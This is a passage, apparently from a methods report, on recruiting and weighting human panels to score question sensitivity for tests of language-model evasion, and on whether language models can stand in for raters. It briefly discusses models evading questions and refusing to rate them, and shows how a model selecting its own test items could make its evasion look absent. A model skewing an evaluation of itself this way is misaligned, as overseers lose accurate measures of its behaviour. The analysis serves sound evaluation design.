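*Anchor items* offer a more direct check on rating habits. They are extra items that researchers have good reason to think are equally sensitive in both countries. Suppose that in the earlier example, raters in country A give a set of anchors an average of 2.0. If raters in country B also give them 2.0, the two groups use the scale in the same way, and the one-point gap on the five test items comes from the items or their translation. If raters in B give the anchors 3.0, the whole gap probably comes from rating habits, and subtracting a point from B's scores makes them identical to A's. If they give the anchors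 2.4, subtracting 0.4 leaves B's items at 2.1, 2.6, 3.1, 3.6 and 4.1. The cut-off of 3 would then keep three items in B, compared with two in A.

Anchors should fall near the middle of the scale. D3CODE gave each rater five plainly inoffensive items and excluded anyone who failed even one of these checks. Such items are good for catching inattentive raters but poor for measuring rating habits, because nearly everyone gives a harmless item the lowest rating, however they use the rest of the scale.

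Suitable anchors are hard to find, because assuming that an item is equally sensitive in two countries assumes part of what the study is trying to find out. Income questions might work among the post-Soviet countries, given Andreenkova's results, but they are personal questions, and people may rate factual questions differently. Another option is to describe a fictional person who, for example, blushes at a question and changes the subject, and ask raters how uncomfortable that person is. Everyone then rates the same behaviour, but blushing or changing the subject may not mean the same thing everywhere.

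A team should therefore use several anchors of different kinds. If raters in country B score all of them about half a point higher, a single correction is reasonable. If they score some higher and others lower, the anchors are not equally sensitive in the two countries, and subtracting the average difference could introduce a new error. It would then be safer to select items separately in each country and not compare score levels between countries.

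## Who should be on the panel, and how do their ratings become a score?

Within a single country, an item's score also depends on who rates it. In the Cato survey, for example, the remark about deporting illegal immigrants offended 59.5% of people when Democrats and Republicans are weighted equally. If opinions within each party stayed the same, a 70% Democratic panel would report 68.5%, and a 70% Republican panel would report 50.5%.

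### Which traits to balance

Politics is the obvious trait to balance, because many uncomfortable questions touch on political disputes. But a panel's liberals and conservatives may also differ in age, sex, ethnicity, religion or education, and any of these could cause a gap between their ratings. Education matters because it affects how familiar people are with research findings.

No panel can fill every combination of these traits. Three political groups, two sexes, three age bands, four ethnic groups, three religious categories and two levels of education make 432 combinations, so even ten raters in each would require 4,320 people. A team has to decide which comparison matters most and recruit groups of equal size for it. It can then keep the other traits similar across those groups, for example by recruiting the same mix of ages among liberals and conservatives.

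Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, did this for age and ethnicity. They wanted to know whether groups of Americans disagree about the safety of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. They aimed for 120 raters, 10 for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. Every rater judged all 350 conversations, so no conversation scored worse than another just because it happened to get harsher raters.

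About 22% of the conversations were on racial topics and 14% on political ones. The form raters filled in asked for their gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age, education, native language and disabilities, but not their politics or religion. The data can show whether Black and White raters disagreed about a conversation, but not whether liberals and conservatives did. Researchers using a panel to rate uncomfortable questions should ask raters about their politics and religion, preferably after the ratings, because people who have just stated their party may answer as its representatives.

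Aroyo and colleagues also didn't get the equal age groups they had planned. They recruited 56 people from Generation Z, 36 millennials and 31 older people, when equal groups would have had about 40 each. Online pools often skew young, and in the United States they have tended to be more liberal than the country. An open invitation would probably fill up with young liberals first, so a team needs to reserve places for other people and keep recruiting until those places are filled. Even then, older conservatives who rate chatbot questions online for money may not be typical of older conservatives in general.

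### Quotas and weights

With a *quota*, the team decides in advance how many people from each group can join the panel. The alternative is *weighting*, which corrects the mix afterwards by counting some people's ratings more than others'. A rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. The paper *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for adjusting samples, defines the weighted average as the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of the weights.

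Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied this idea to labels for offensive language. In their example, people who readily see language as offensive make up half the population but only three of every nine raters. Their weight is 0.5 divided by 0.333, or 1.5, and everyone else's is 0.75. The researchers simulated labels for 3,000 tweets and duplicated those from the under-represented group, which has the same effect as doubling their weight. Training on the unbalanced labels made a classifier worse at predicting what share of people would call a tweet offensive, and adding the duplicates largely fixed this. The results for hate speech were less stable, probably because few tweets had that label.

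This was a favourable test because Eckman and colleagues had invented the two types of people and knew which type produced each label. On a real panel, weights correct only for measured traits.

Weighting also makes an average less precise. A standard approximation for the *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If we weight 70 liberals and 30 conservatives so that the two groups count equally, their average is about as precise as one from 84 unweighted raters. With 95 liberals and 5 conservatives, it is about as precise as one from 19 unweighted raters, because each conservative's rating counts as much as 19 liberals' ratings.

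Weighting can't make up for having too few raters in a group when the goal is to compare groups, since five conservatives still provide only five conservative opinions. But quotas and weighting work well together. A team can use quotas to recruit equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, report each group's average, and then weight the groups by their share of the population if it also wants a national figure.

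### Losing the most offended raters

Weighting assumes that, among people with the same measured traits, whether someone takes part is unrelated to the answers they would give. This may not hold when the material is offensive. Suppose 100 conservatives start rating an item, but 20 of them quit because they find it extremely offensive and would have given it a 5. The other 80 give it an average of 2.5. The true average is 3.0, but the panel reports 2.5, and giving the remaining conservatives more weight doesn't change that.

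Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens on a panel like this. Aroyo and colleagues let people quit at any time and warned them that the conversations might contain offensive content. They don't report how many people left, or how many read the warning and never started. Such warnings are necessary, but they probably put off some of the people whose reactions a sensitivity panel most needs.

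A team can at least keep track of the losses. It can add a "too uncomfortable to rate" button to each item, so that people can skip it without abandoning the whole task, and still pay them in full. Showing the items in random order spreads the effect of quitting across the set. The team can also report a range for each score. In the example, the average would range from 2.2, if everyone who quit had chosen 1, to 3.0, if they had all chosen 5.

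Checks for careless work can also change who is on the panel. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their counts before and after show that this removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and six of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. Those raters may well have been careless, but a rater who sincerely finds none of the questions sensitive will also give them all the same rating. It is safer to remove raters for failing items with an obvious answer, and to report how many were removed from each group.

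### How many raters are enough

The number of raters depends on what the team wants to detect. To find a gap between the averages of two groups, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

The 1.96 is for a test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 is for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. SD is the standard deviation of ratings within a group. With an SD of 1.2 on a five-point scale, the formula gives these numbers.

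| Gap to detect on one item | Raters needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 23 |
| 0.5 points | 91 |
| 0.25 points | 362 |

DICES is large for its field, where three to five raters per item is normal, but after the removals it had only 23 Black and 25 White raters. With groups of that size and the same SD on a five-point scale, a gap on a single item would have to be at least about one point to be detected reliably. Between two of the 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, with about ten people in each, the gap would have to be about 1.5 points.

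A team that tests many items will also find some gaps by chance. If it tests 200 items at the 5% level and the groups don't differ on any of them, about ten will still appear to show a gap. The strictest common correction divides the 5% by the number of items, which raises the number of raters needed to detect a half-point gap from 91 to about 234 per group. A team that only wants to describe the items could instead publish each gap with its margin of error.

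An overall average needs fewer people. Its *reliability* is

item variance / (item variance + residual variance / *n*)

where the item variance measures how much the items truly differ in sensitivity, the residual variance measures how much individual ratings of the same item differ, and *n* is the number of raters per item. The result is the correlation to expect between the scores from two separate panels of the same size, recruited in the same way. With an item variance of 0.5 and a residual variance of 1.5, it is 0.25 for one rater, 0.63 for five, 0.77 for ten and 0.91 for 30.

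Thirty raters would therefore be enough to rank these items fairly consistently. But if the items were all similarly uncomfortable, with an item variance of only 0.2, reliability with 30 raters would fall to 0.80. High reliability also doesn't show that the panel is representative, because two panels that are both 70% liberal could agree almost perfectly and misjudge the country's views in the same way.

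The group gap therefore determines the size of the panel. For 200 items and two groups of 91 raters, a team needs 36,400 ratings, the same number of conversation ratings that DICES has after the removals. Each of its 104 remaining raters judged 350 conversations, which takes nearly 12 hours at the median time of two minutes per conversation. If each rater judges only 20 items, as suggested earlier for the two-page form, the team needs 1,820 people. Paying each person $22.50, the amount DIVE's raters earned, would cost about $41,000 before any platform fees.

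### More items or more raters?

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters, though their purpose was to compare models. They simulated one model that matches human opinion perfectly and another with random noise added, then looked for the smallest set of human ratings that would show the first to be better. They fitted the simulation to real datasets, including DICES and D3CODE, the collection of comments that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

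The best number of raters per comment depended on how they scored the models. With D3CODE and a moderate amount of noise, scoring by agreement with the majority took 2,500 ratings and worked best with two raters per comment. Comparing the full spread of opinion took only 1,000 ratings and worked best with 140 raters per comment. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a plain-language account of the work, advises using more than ten raters per item if the range of opinion matters. But 1,000 ratings at 140 per comment cover only about seven comments. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but seven questions are too few to represent all the subjects that people find uncomfortable.

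Other simulations also favour more raters than is customary. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that telling models apart by their distance from the average human rating took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. These simulations treated every rating as independent, as if each person rated only one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* and resampled real raters along with all their answers. On a similar measure, the best number of raters per DICES conversation rose from 40 to 100. In another dataset, where separate sets of people rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models by majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500. A team that splits its items among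 many raters should therefore mix the items at random instead of giving each set of people a fixed batch.

Other results favor rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt in which, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget can be better spent on new items than on repeated labels.

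These findings matter less for choosing questions than for ranking models. A team ranking models can compensate for having few raters by adding items, because errors on individual items partly cancel out. But rating more items does little to correct an error in any one item's sensitivity score, which the team needs when choosing questions.

A team with too many candidate items can screen them first with a small panel. Rating 1,000 items with 91 people per group would take 182,000 ratings. If ten people per group rated all 1,000 and a full panel then rated the most promising 200, the total would be 56,400. With ten raters, a group's average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is precise enough to discard items that both groups rate near the bottom. The full panel's ratings should replace the screening ratings rather than be combined with them, because some items will have passed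 only because their screening ratings were too high by chance.

### Three items with the same average

Before calculating a score, a team has to choose which ratings from the form to use. For a test of evasion, the most relevant are the ratings of the answer that the evidence supports. Discomfort, offence and reluctance to speak can be scored separately, but if they are combined, the team also has to choose how. In DICES, a conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of 16 safety questions. This rule makes a concern hard to overlook, but mistakes add up. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, would rate about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe.

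The method for combining people's ratings matters more. Suppose two political groups of equal size, L and C, rate three items from 1 (not at all offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive).

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in group L | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Average in group C | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Mean on a balanced panel | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean on a panel that is 70% L | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
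| Highest-group score | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Lowest-group score | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Group gap (L minus C) | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

On a balanced panel, all three items get the same mean rating, although A outrages group L, C outrages the other group, and B moderately bothers both. On the panel that is 70% L, A looks the most sensitive and C the least. A test built from that panel's top items would mostly measure whether models give answers that upset group L, and its authors might not notice.

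Using the mean lets one person's indifference offset another's distress. It also requires deciding how much each person's reaction counts. Weighting by population counts every person equally, so a group that makes up 2% of the country has almost no influence on the score. Weighting every group equally gives each member of that small group far more influence than a member of a larger one.

The *highest-group score* is the average rating from the group that minds the item most, so an item counts as sensitive if any one group objects, however comfortable the others are. It suits teams that want to cover everyone's taboos, including those of minorities. However, the score tends to rise with the number of groups. If ten groups of ten raters all have the same true average and an SD of 1.2, the highest of their ten averages will typically be almost 0.6 points too high by chance.

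With the *lowest-group score*, an item counts as sensitive only if every group minds it. B ranks highest, which suits a test meant to look fair to both sides. But a question that deeply upsets only one group gets a low score. Chance also lowers this score when there are many small groups.

The *group gap* shows which group finds an item more sensitive, and its sign is useful for balancing a test. It doesn't measure how sensitive the item is, since an item that both groups rate 1 has the same gap as B. None of these scores shows disagreement within a group, so the share of each group choosing 4 or 5 is also worth reporting.

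If a team publishes each group's average and number of raters, other people can calculate whichever score they prefer. If it publishes only the mean, they can't tell that A and C were different.

### Separating harsh raters from sensitive items

Simple averages work well when everyone rates every item. When each person rates only 20 of 200, some items will happen to get harsher raters. A *multilevel model* corrects for this by splitting each rating into parts:

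rating = overall average + item + rater + group + item-by-group + remainder

The item term is how much more sensitive an item is than average, across all groups. The rater term is how much higher a person tends to rate everything than others in the same group, and the group term is how much higher a whole group tends to rate everything than average. The item-by-group term is how far a group's rating of an item differs from what the other terms predict. In the three-item example, the overall average is 3 and the item and group terms are all zero. The differences between the groups appear only in the item-by-group terms, which for item A are +1.5 for group L and −1.5 for group C.

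The model also pulls uncertain estimates toward zero, so a few unusual raters don't create a large apparent difference. If the item-by-group terms have a variance of 0.3 and the remainder has a variance of 1.5, the model keeps roughly 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.5/*n*) of an observed departure, where *n* is the number of raters in the group. With ten raters, it keeps two-thirds, so a departure of 0.9 points becomes 0.6. With 91 raters, the same departure becomes about 0.85.

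This adjustment reduces false alarms, but it also gives less weight to the views of small groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which uses such models to study conversation ratings, includes ten raters who identified as Indigenous, a category its researchers believed had never been studied as a predictor of rating behaviour. If ten such raters strongly objected to an item, the model would partly discount their objection until more raters from their group had rated it. For a group that matters to the test, recruiting more raters is better than relying on the adjustment.

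The team also has to decide whether to remove the group term from the scores, which treats a difference between groups as a rating habit, or keep it, which treats the difference as real. As with differences between countries, the team can't tell which is right from the ratings alone, though anchor items may help.

### Uneven scales and forced choices

All these scores treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Edwards avoided that assumption by scaling his personality statements with *successive intervals*, a method that estimates the width of each step from the ratings. Diers also used it to compare students and young offenders. The table shows how it works for two invented items on a five-point scale.

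| Share of raters choosing | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 or lower | 50% | 16% |
| 3 or lower | 69% | 31% |
| 4 or lower | 93% | 69% |

1. Convert each share to a *z-score*, the point on a standard normal curve with that share below it. For X these are about −1, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and for Y they are −2, −1, −0.5 and 0.5.
2. Subtract neighbouring z-scores to get the width of each category. For both items, category 2 is 1.0 wide, category 3 is 0.5 and category 4 is 1.0. With real data the items would differ somewhat, and the researcher would average them.
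3. Lay the widths end to end. If the boundary between 1 and 2 is at zero, the next boundaries are at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5.
4. Find each item's median on this new scale. Half of the raters put X at 2 or lower, so its score is 1.0. The median for Y falls halfway through category 4, at 2.0.

In this example, raters use "3" for a narrow range of feelings, so moving across it means less than moving across "2" or "4". The method assumes that reactions to each item follow a bell curve, which they don't when a panel is split. Item A's ratings would cluster near 5 and 1, and its median would fall in the middle, where there are hardly any ratings. Each group's ratings should therefore be scaled separately. The groups also need to be large, because z-scores change quickly at the extremes. Diers had only 40 young offenders, and whether one or two of 40 people choose the lowest category changes the z-score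 by about 0.3. The median is also the same whether the most upset raters are slightly or extremely upset.

In *best-worst scaling*, raters see four items at a time and pick the most and the least offensive, instead of giving each item a number. *Ruddit* (2021), which used the method to score the offensiveness of Reddit comments, explains that showing four items is efficient because the two picks give the order of five of the six possible pairs. If a rater picks A as the most offensive and D as the least, only the order of B and C is unknown. A simple score for an item is the number of times raters picked it as the most offensive minus the number of times they picked it as the least, divided by the number of times they saw it. If 12 raters saw an item, and seven picked it as the most offensive and one as the least, it would score (7 − 1) / 12 = 0.5.

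In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people judge how positive or negative words and phrases were. Best-worst scaling needed three judgements per term to match the reliability of ten ordinary ratings. For 200 items, that would be 600 judgements of four items each, compared with 2,000 single ratings. The method may save less work on a sensitivity panel, since people probably agree more about whether a word is positive than about what is offensive.

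The scores are also purely relative. Raters must choose a "most offensive" question even from four that they don't mind, so a person who minds nothing has as much influence as one who minds everything. This removes differences in rating habits, but also real differences in how easily groups take offence. Pooling the groups would hide the contrast between A and C just as the mean does, because L's choices would cancel out C's. Best-worst scaling is therefore most useful for ranking items within a group, alongside ordinary ratings of a few items to show whether the top-ranked ones actually make people uncomfortable.

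### Judges with strong views

Psychologists disagreed long ago about whether judges' own opinions distort a scale. In *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (1932), Hinckley had people sort 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans into 11 piles, from least to most favourable. The judges were supposed to ignore their own opinions, and he concluded that they had, because sympathetic and hostile judges produced nearly the same scale.

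When Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif repeated the task with Hinckley's statements in 1952, judges who strongly supported equality for Black Americans put many of the moderate statements in the unfavourable piles, close to the openly hostile ones. Hovland and Sherif suggested that Hinckley may have missed this because he had discarded anyone who put 30 or more statements in one pile, assuming they were careless. They found that this rule would have removed many of the judges with the strongest views. A modern team that removes raters for giving too many identical answers risks excluding people with strong views in the same way.

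In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif describes people as judging other positions by their distance from their own, and notes that people may put items in the same order but group them differently. On a sensitivity panel, a committed activist and an indifferent neighbour might agree which of five questions is the most offensive, but the activist could give four of them a 5 while the neighbour gives only one a 5. Scores based on rank would hide this difference, and the mean rating would depend on how many activists were on the panel.

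Whether this is an error depends on what the raters are asked. Hinckley's judges were supposed to describe the statements, so any influence of their own opinions was a flaw. The same is true when raters predict how other people will react. But when raters report their own reactions, a strong reaction from an activist is a correct answer. Recruitment could still skew the panel, because people with strong views may be keener to join a panel about controversial questions. Asking raters how strongly they hold their political views, as well as what those views are, would let a team check whether its liberals and conservatives are equally committed. If the conservatives are mostly moderate and the liberals are mostly activists, that difference could produce a gap between the two groups' ratings, even if the panel has 91 of each.

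## Can a language model stand in for the human raters?

At the rates in the previous section, having two groups of 91 people rate one item would cost about $205. A language model can rate thousands of items for a tiny fraction of that, and researchers can tell it to answer as a young Black woman, an elderly White man or anyone else they would otherwise have to recruit. If its ratings matched real people's, a team could rate far more items than it can now afford, or skip the panel.

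The usual technique is *sociodemographic prompting*, adding a description of a person to the request. A researcher might write, "You are a 62-year-old woman who left education after high school. How offensive do you find this comment, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very)?" and then submit the same comment with a different profile. With many models, the researcher can also see the probability of each of the five answers, so one request gives a distribution of simulated ratings.

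In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) give an example that uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and a Reddit comment that four men and four women had rated. The commenter hoped that courts would strike down laws on what women can do with their bodies.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.5 |
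| Model, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 3.5 |
| Model, profile of a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Model, profile of a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.2 |

Giving the model the man's profile brought its output close to the men's ratings. With the woman's profile, it classed the comment as inoffensive with near certainty, although one of the four women had given the comment the highest offensiveness rating. Four people are too few to show what women in general think of the comment, but the example shows how a model given a profile can produce a single opinion where the group is divided.

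### How simulated ratings compare with real ones

Much of the evidence comes from POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 ratings by Americans that includes how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite work emails are. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used it to test nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several smaller open ones. When the question didn't specify a rater's identity, the models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Adding an identity did not reliably help. It improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black raters would find a comment but made no difference to GPT-4's, and it made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings.

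Earlier studies contradicted each other about which groups models resemble, which gave reason to doubt results from a single dataset. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets of offensive or hateful text with 219,359 human ratings. The correlation between the models' ratings and the average human rating ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. On three of the datasets, the models matched the consensus better than a typical individual rater did, but this is a low bar because single ratings are so noisy.

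The only group difference that held across all five datasets was that the models matched White raters better than Black raters. Part of this gap may come from the smaller number of Black raters. About 13% of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings in this study came from Black raters and 79% from White raters, so a typical comment had about one Black rater and seven White ones. The Black raters' average is therefore noisier and would correlate less with a model's ratings even if the model predicted both groups equally well. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalized the numbers of Black and White raters, the gap shrank but did not disappear for the models trained as assistants.

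Alipour and colleagues also tried to predict when a model would give exactly the same rating as a person. Gender and ethnicity explained very little (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no improvement over guessing). The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when they added how much raters disagreed about the text, how harsh the rater was and how close the rater was to their group's average. Some of that increase is almost automatic, since a model that tracks the average will agree more often with people near the average. But the models also agreed more with raters who took offence easily, so a team that used the models in place of people might overestimate how sensitive its questions are.

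*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with a simple baseline that always predicted the dataset's average rating. On offensiveness, Llama 3.3 70B missed individual ratings by an average of 0.78 points, compared with 0.82 for the baseline. The other three models did worse than random guessing. Llama clearly beat the baseline on the safety of chatbot conversations and did somewhat better on toxic comments, but did worse on politeness and on how well doctors communicate with patients.

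Simulated ratings were more useful as extra training data. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how individuals would rate a text. Mixing simulated ratings with human ones improved its predictions for offensiveness and safety, but made little difference for politeness and none for the doctors. Xu and colleagues still advise against ever substituting simulated ratings for human ones.

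Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and their results help explain why profiles fail. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but a Black profile raised the assistant models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The profiles seem to have exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and introduced one for women that was almost absent from the human ratings. Larger assistant models matched people better overall, but profiles helped them no more than they helped smaller ones.

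Profiles worked better in *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In these models, a profile brought the ratings closer to those of every group on average, so the assistant training may cause the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* reports in its subtitle that adding more attributes to a profile can reduce agreement with people.

A model may also describe a group as outsiders see it. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) examined this with questions that Democrats and Republicans answer differently, such as whether Republicans would undermine democracy to help their party. Short profiles did not reproduce these differences well. When base models wrote life stories as long interviews and then used them as profiles, their answers were up to 87% closer to the human ones. In a sensitivity panel, a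 simulated conservative's "own reaction" could therefore be a prediction of how conservatives react, and people's predictions of each other's reactions are often wrong.

The same risk arises when models simulate raters from other countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares models with 25,422 people in 90 societies who rated how appropriate various behaviours are in different situations. If models also understate how much countries differ over sensitive questions, a simulated foreign panel would make scores from the home country seem to apply abroad better than they do.

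Results from the most recent models in these comparisons do not establish that a model can replace human raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each method estimated the average rating in three age groups, with a margin of error, and the paper counted how often the true average fell within that margin. With a sound method, it should do so nearly every time. When GPT-5.2 was prompted with profiles, the true average fell within the margin 93% of the time for politeness but only 13% for offensiveness. For people aged 35 to 49, it fell outside the margin in all 20 trials. Across the eight models, profiles gave the most erratic results and were frequently the worst way to prompt.

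Later models may do better, and human ratings are an imperfect standard. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* acknowledges that noise in the ratings can hide or distort real group differences. But the same noise affected every method Mehrotra and colleagues tried, and the methods that combined GPT-5.2 with a small human sample succeeded 95% of the time.

### Would a model recognise an uncomfortable question?

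Models may be least reliable on the questions that an evasion test needs. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, three models answered ten questions from a 2020 American election survey as 5,441 invented respondents. All three leaned towards the socially desirable answers. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's respondents chose to increase government spending on health insurance about 20 percentage points more often than real respondents did. On every question with a socially desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so some of this lean may be political.

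The researchers tried four remedies. They reworded the questions in neutral, third-person language, reversed their meaning, told the model to value logic, or promised that nobody would judge its answers. The last two pushed GPT-4.1-mini further towards the desirable answers, although a survey designer might say similar things to a nervous respondent. Reversing the questions gave unstable results.

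Rewording helped GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but not Llama 3.1 70B. The most dependable change was to ask what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. For both models that benefited, this reduced the average distance from people's answers on the study's measure of desirability by about a fifth, so most of the bias remained.

Party and ideology were the only parts of the profile that did much to reproduce real differences between groups of respondents, which is more encouraging for a panel that compares political groups. Most of the offensiveness studies built their profiles from race, gender, age and education, so they may underestimate how well a model could imitate liberals and conservatives. But party predicts opinions about policy unusually well, and it may not predict as well which factual questions make someone uncomfortable.

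*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) shows that models can be biased in either direction when they label text. Kotte tested three small 7-billion-parameter models on six sets of tweets. Zephyr failed to label 73% of the offensive tweets as offensive, while Mistral labelled 60% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech. All three models made opinions on abortion look milder than they were. Human labels put 67.5% of the tweets against abortion, but the models' estimates ranged from 28% to 44%. None of the four prompts tested corrected these errors across the models.

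In an evasion test, a rater like Zephyr would leave out many uncomfortable questions, and one like Mistral would fill the test with questions nobody minds. But neither study asked models to rate how uncomfortable people would find a well-supported answer. A model could give socially desirable answers and still be good at predicting which answers people dislike, since avoiding a subject requires some ability to recognise it. It would be more likely to miss subjects its developers never thought to make it careful about.

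### Letting a model choose its own test

A language model would be a poor choice to select the items for a test of its own evasion, even if it predicted people's reactions fairly well. The training that makes a model hedge on a question probably also affects how sensitive it rates that question. Its ratings and evasions would then be correlated for reasons unrelated to people's discomfort.

Suppose a team has 100 candidate questions with well-supported answers, and people find 40 of them uncomfortable. A model evades 20 of those 40 and 5 of the other 60. The evasion rate the team measures on sensitive questions depends on how it identifies those questions.

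| How the team identifies sensitive questions | Evasion on sensitive questions | Evasion on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| People rate them | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| The model's ratings flag exactly the questions it evades | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0 of 75 (0%) |
| The model refuses to rate the questions it evades, the team drops them, and its other ratings match people's | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 55 (0%) |

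The model behaves identically in all three rows when it answers the questions. The second and third rows are extreme, but Sun, Choi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Tulu 2 refused fairly often to give offensiveness ratings, particularly when the prompt mentioned groups such as Black people. No published study seems to have measured how much this kind of selection changes a model's evasion score.

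Using another company's model only reduces the problem, because models share many of the same tendencies. The 23 models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested came from five developers, yet all of them matched college-educated raters best when given no profile. Developers also train on much of the same text. A close relative of the tested model, such as an earlier version, is an even worse choice. If a team used a GPT model to pick questions for comparing GPT with Claude, the test would over-represent questions that GPT models treat as sensitive, and the ranking could partly reflect that choice of model. The same concern applies when a model writes the questions, as in the set based on Human Rights Watch news.

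### Uses that a team can check

Drafting questions is the safest job to give a model, because people still decide which ones are sensitive. The main risk is that the model leaves subjects out. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), a model asked to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions occasionally refused the most offensive ones. Questions for an evasion test are usually milder, but a model asked for 500 awkward questions could omit a whole subject, which is harder to notice than a refusal. A team can use several models and ask people from each group on its panel to add missing questions.

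A model can also screen out questions that clearly bother nobody before people rate the rest. The screen should discard only the questions the model rates lowest, and people should check a random sample of the discards. If the panel finds none of 100 randomly chosen discards sensitive, the share of sensitive questions among all the discards is probably below 3%. That could still mean losing up to 30 sensitive questions out of 1,000 discards, which may be acceptable if plenty remain. If the panel finds ten, the screen is discarding too many questions. Kotte's three models would have missed between 26% and 73% of the offensive tweets. He warns that these figures don't carry over to larger models, so each team has to measure how much its own model misses.

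Finally, a model can rate a large set of questions, and human ratings of a sample can correct its average. Suppose a model's ratings of 1,000 questions average 3.2, and people rate a random 200 of them. If the model rated those 200 an average of 0.5 points higher than people did, the corrected average for all 1,000 is 2.7. Mehrotra and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction with 200 human ratings of offensiveness. It cut the average error from 19.7 percentage points, for GPT-5.2 with profiles, to 3.9. They also tried collecting more ratings from the groups that the model predicted worst. That slightly reduced the error for people over 50 but raised the average error across age groups to 6.0.

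This correction works for a group's average over many questions, but a team choosing questions needs a score for each one. Subtracting 0.5 from every rating doesn't change the order of the questions, so any that the model ranked wrongly stay in the wrong place. Averages can also hide large errors. Zephyr's estimate that 43% of Kotte's tweets were hate speech was exactly right, but only because the number of hateful tweets it missed matched the number of harmless ones it flagged.

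Kotte recommends checking a model against 50 to 100 human-labelled examples before relying on it. A team with 1,000 questions could have people rate the sensitivity of 300, chosen at random, and use 200 of those as examples for the model or to adjust its ratings. It would then compare the model's predictions with people's ratings on the other 100, separately for each group. The team should also check the uncomfortable questions on their own, because a model can get a high correlation just by separating clearly sensitive topics, such as cousin marriage, from clearly neutral ones, such as boiling water. If the predictions hold up, the team can use them to decide which of the remaining 700 questions to send to the panel next, while still using people's ratings as the final scores.

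## How do sensitivity scores decide which questions enter a test?

Once a team has a score for every candidate question, it has to decide which to keep. Exam boards have long used varied panels to make a similar decision, although their aim is to remove sensitive questions.

### How exam boards screen questions

The ACT, an American university admissions test, needs many new questions each year. Lin and Steedle's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* describes how ACT checks them.

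1. Reviewers read each new item for bias and insensitive content before any student sees it.
2. Students answer the surviving items in a short extra booklet after the ordinary test. ACT aims for about 1,000 responses to each item.
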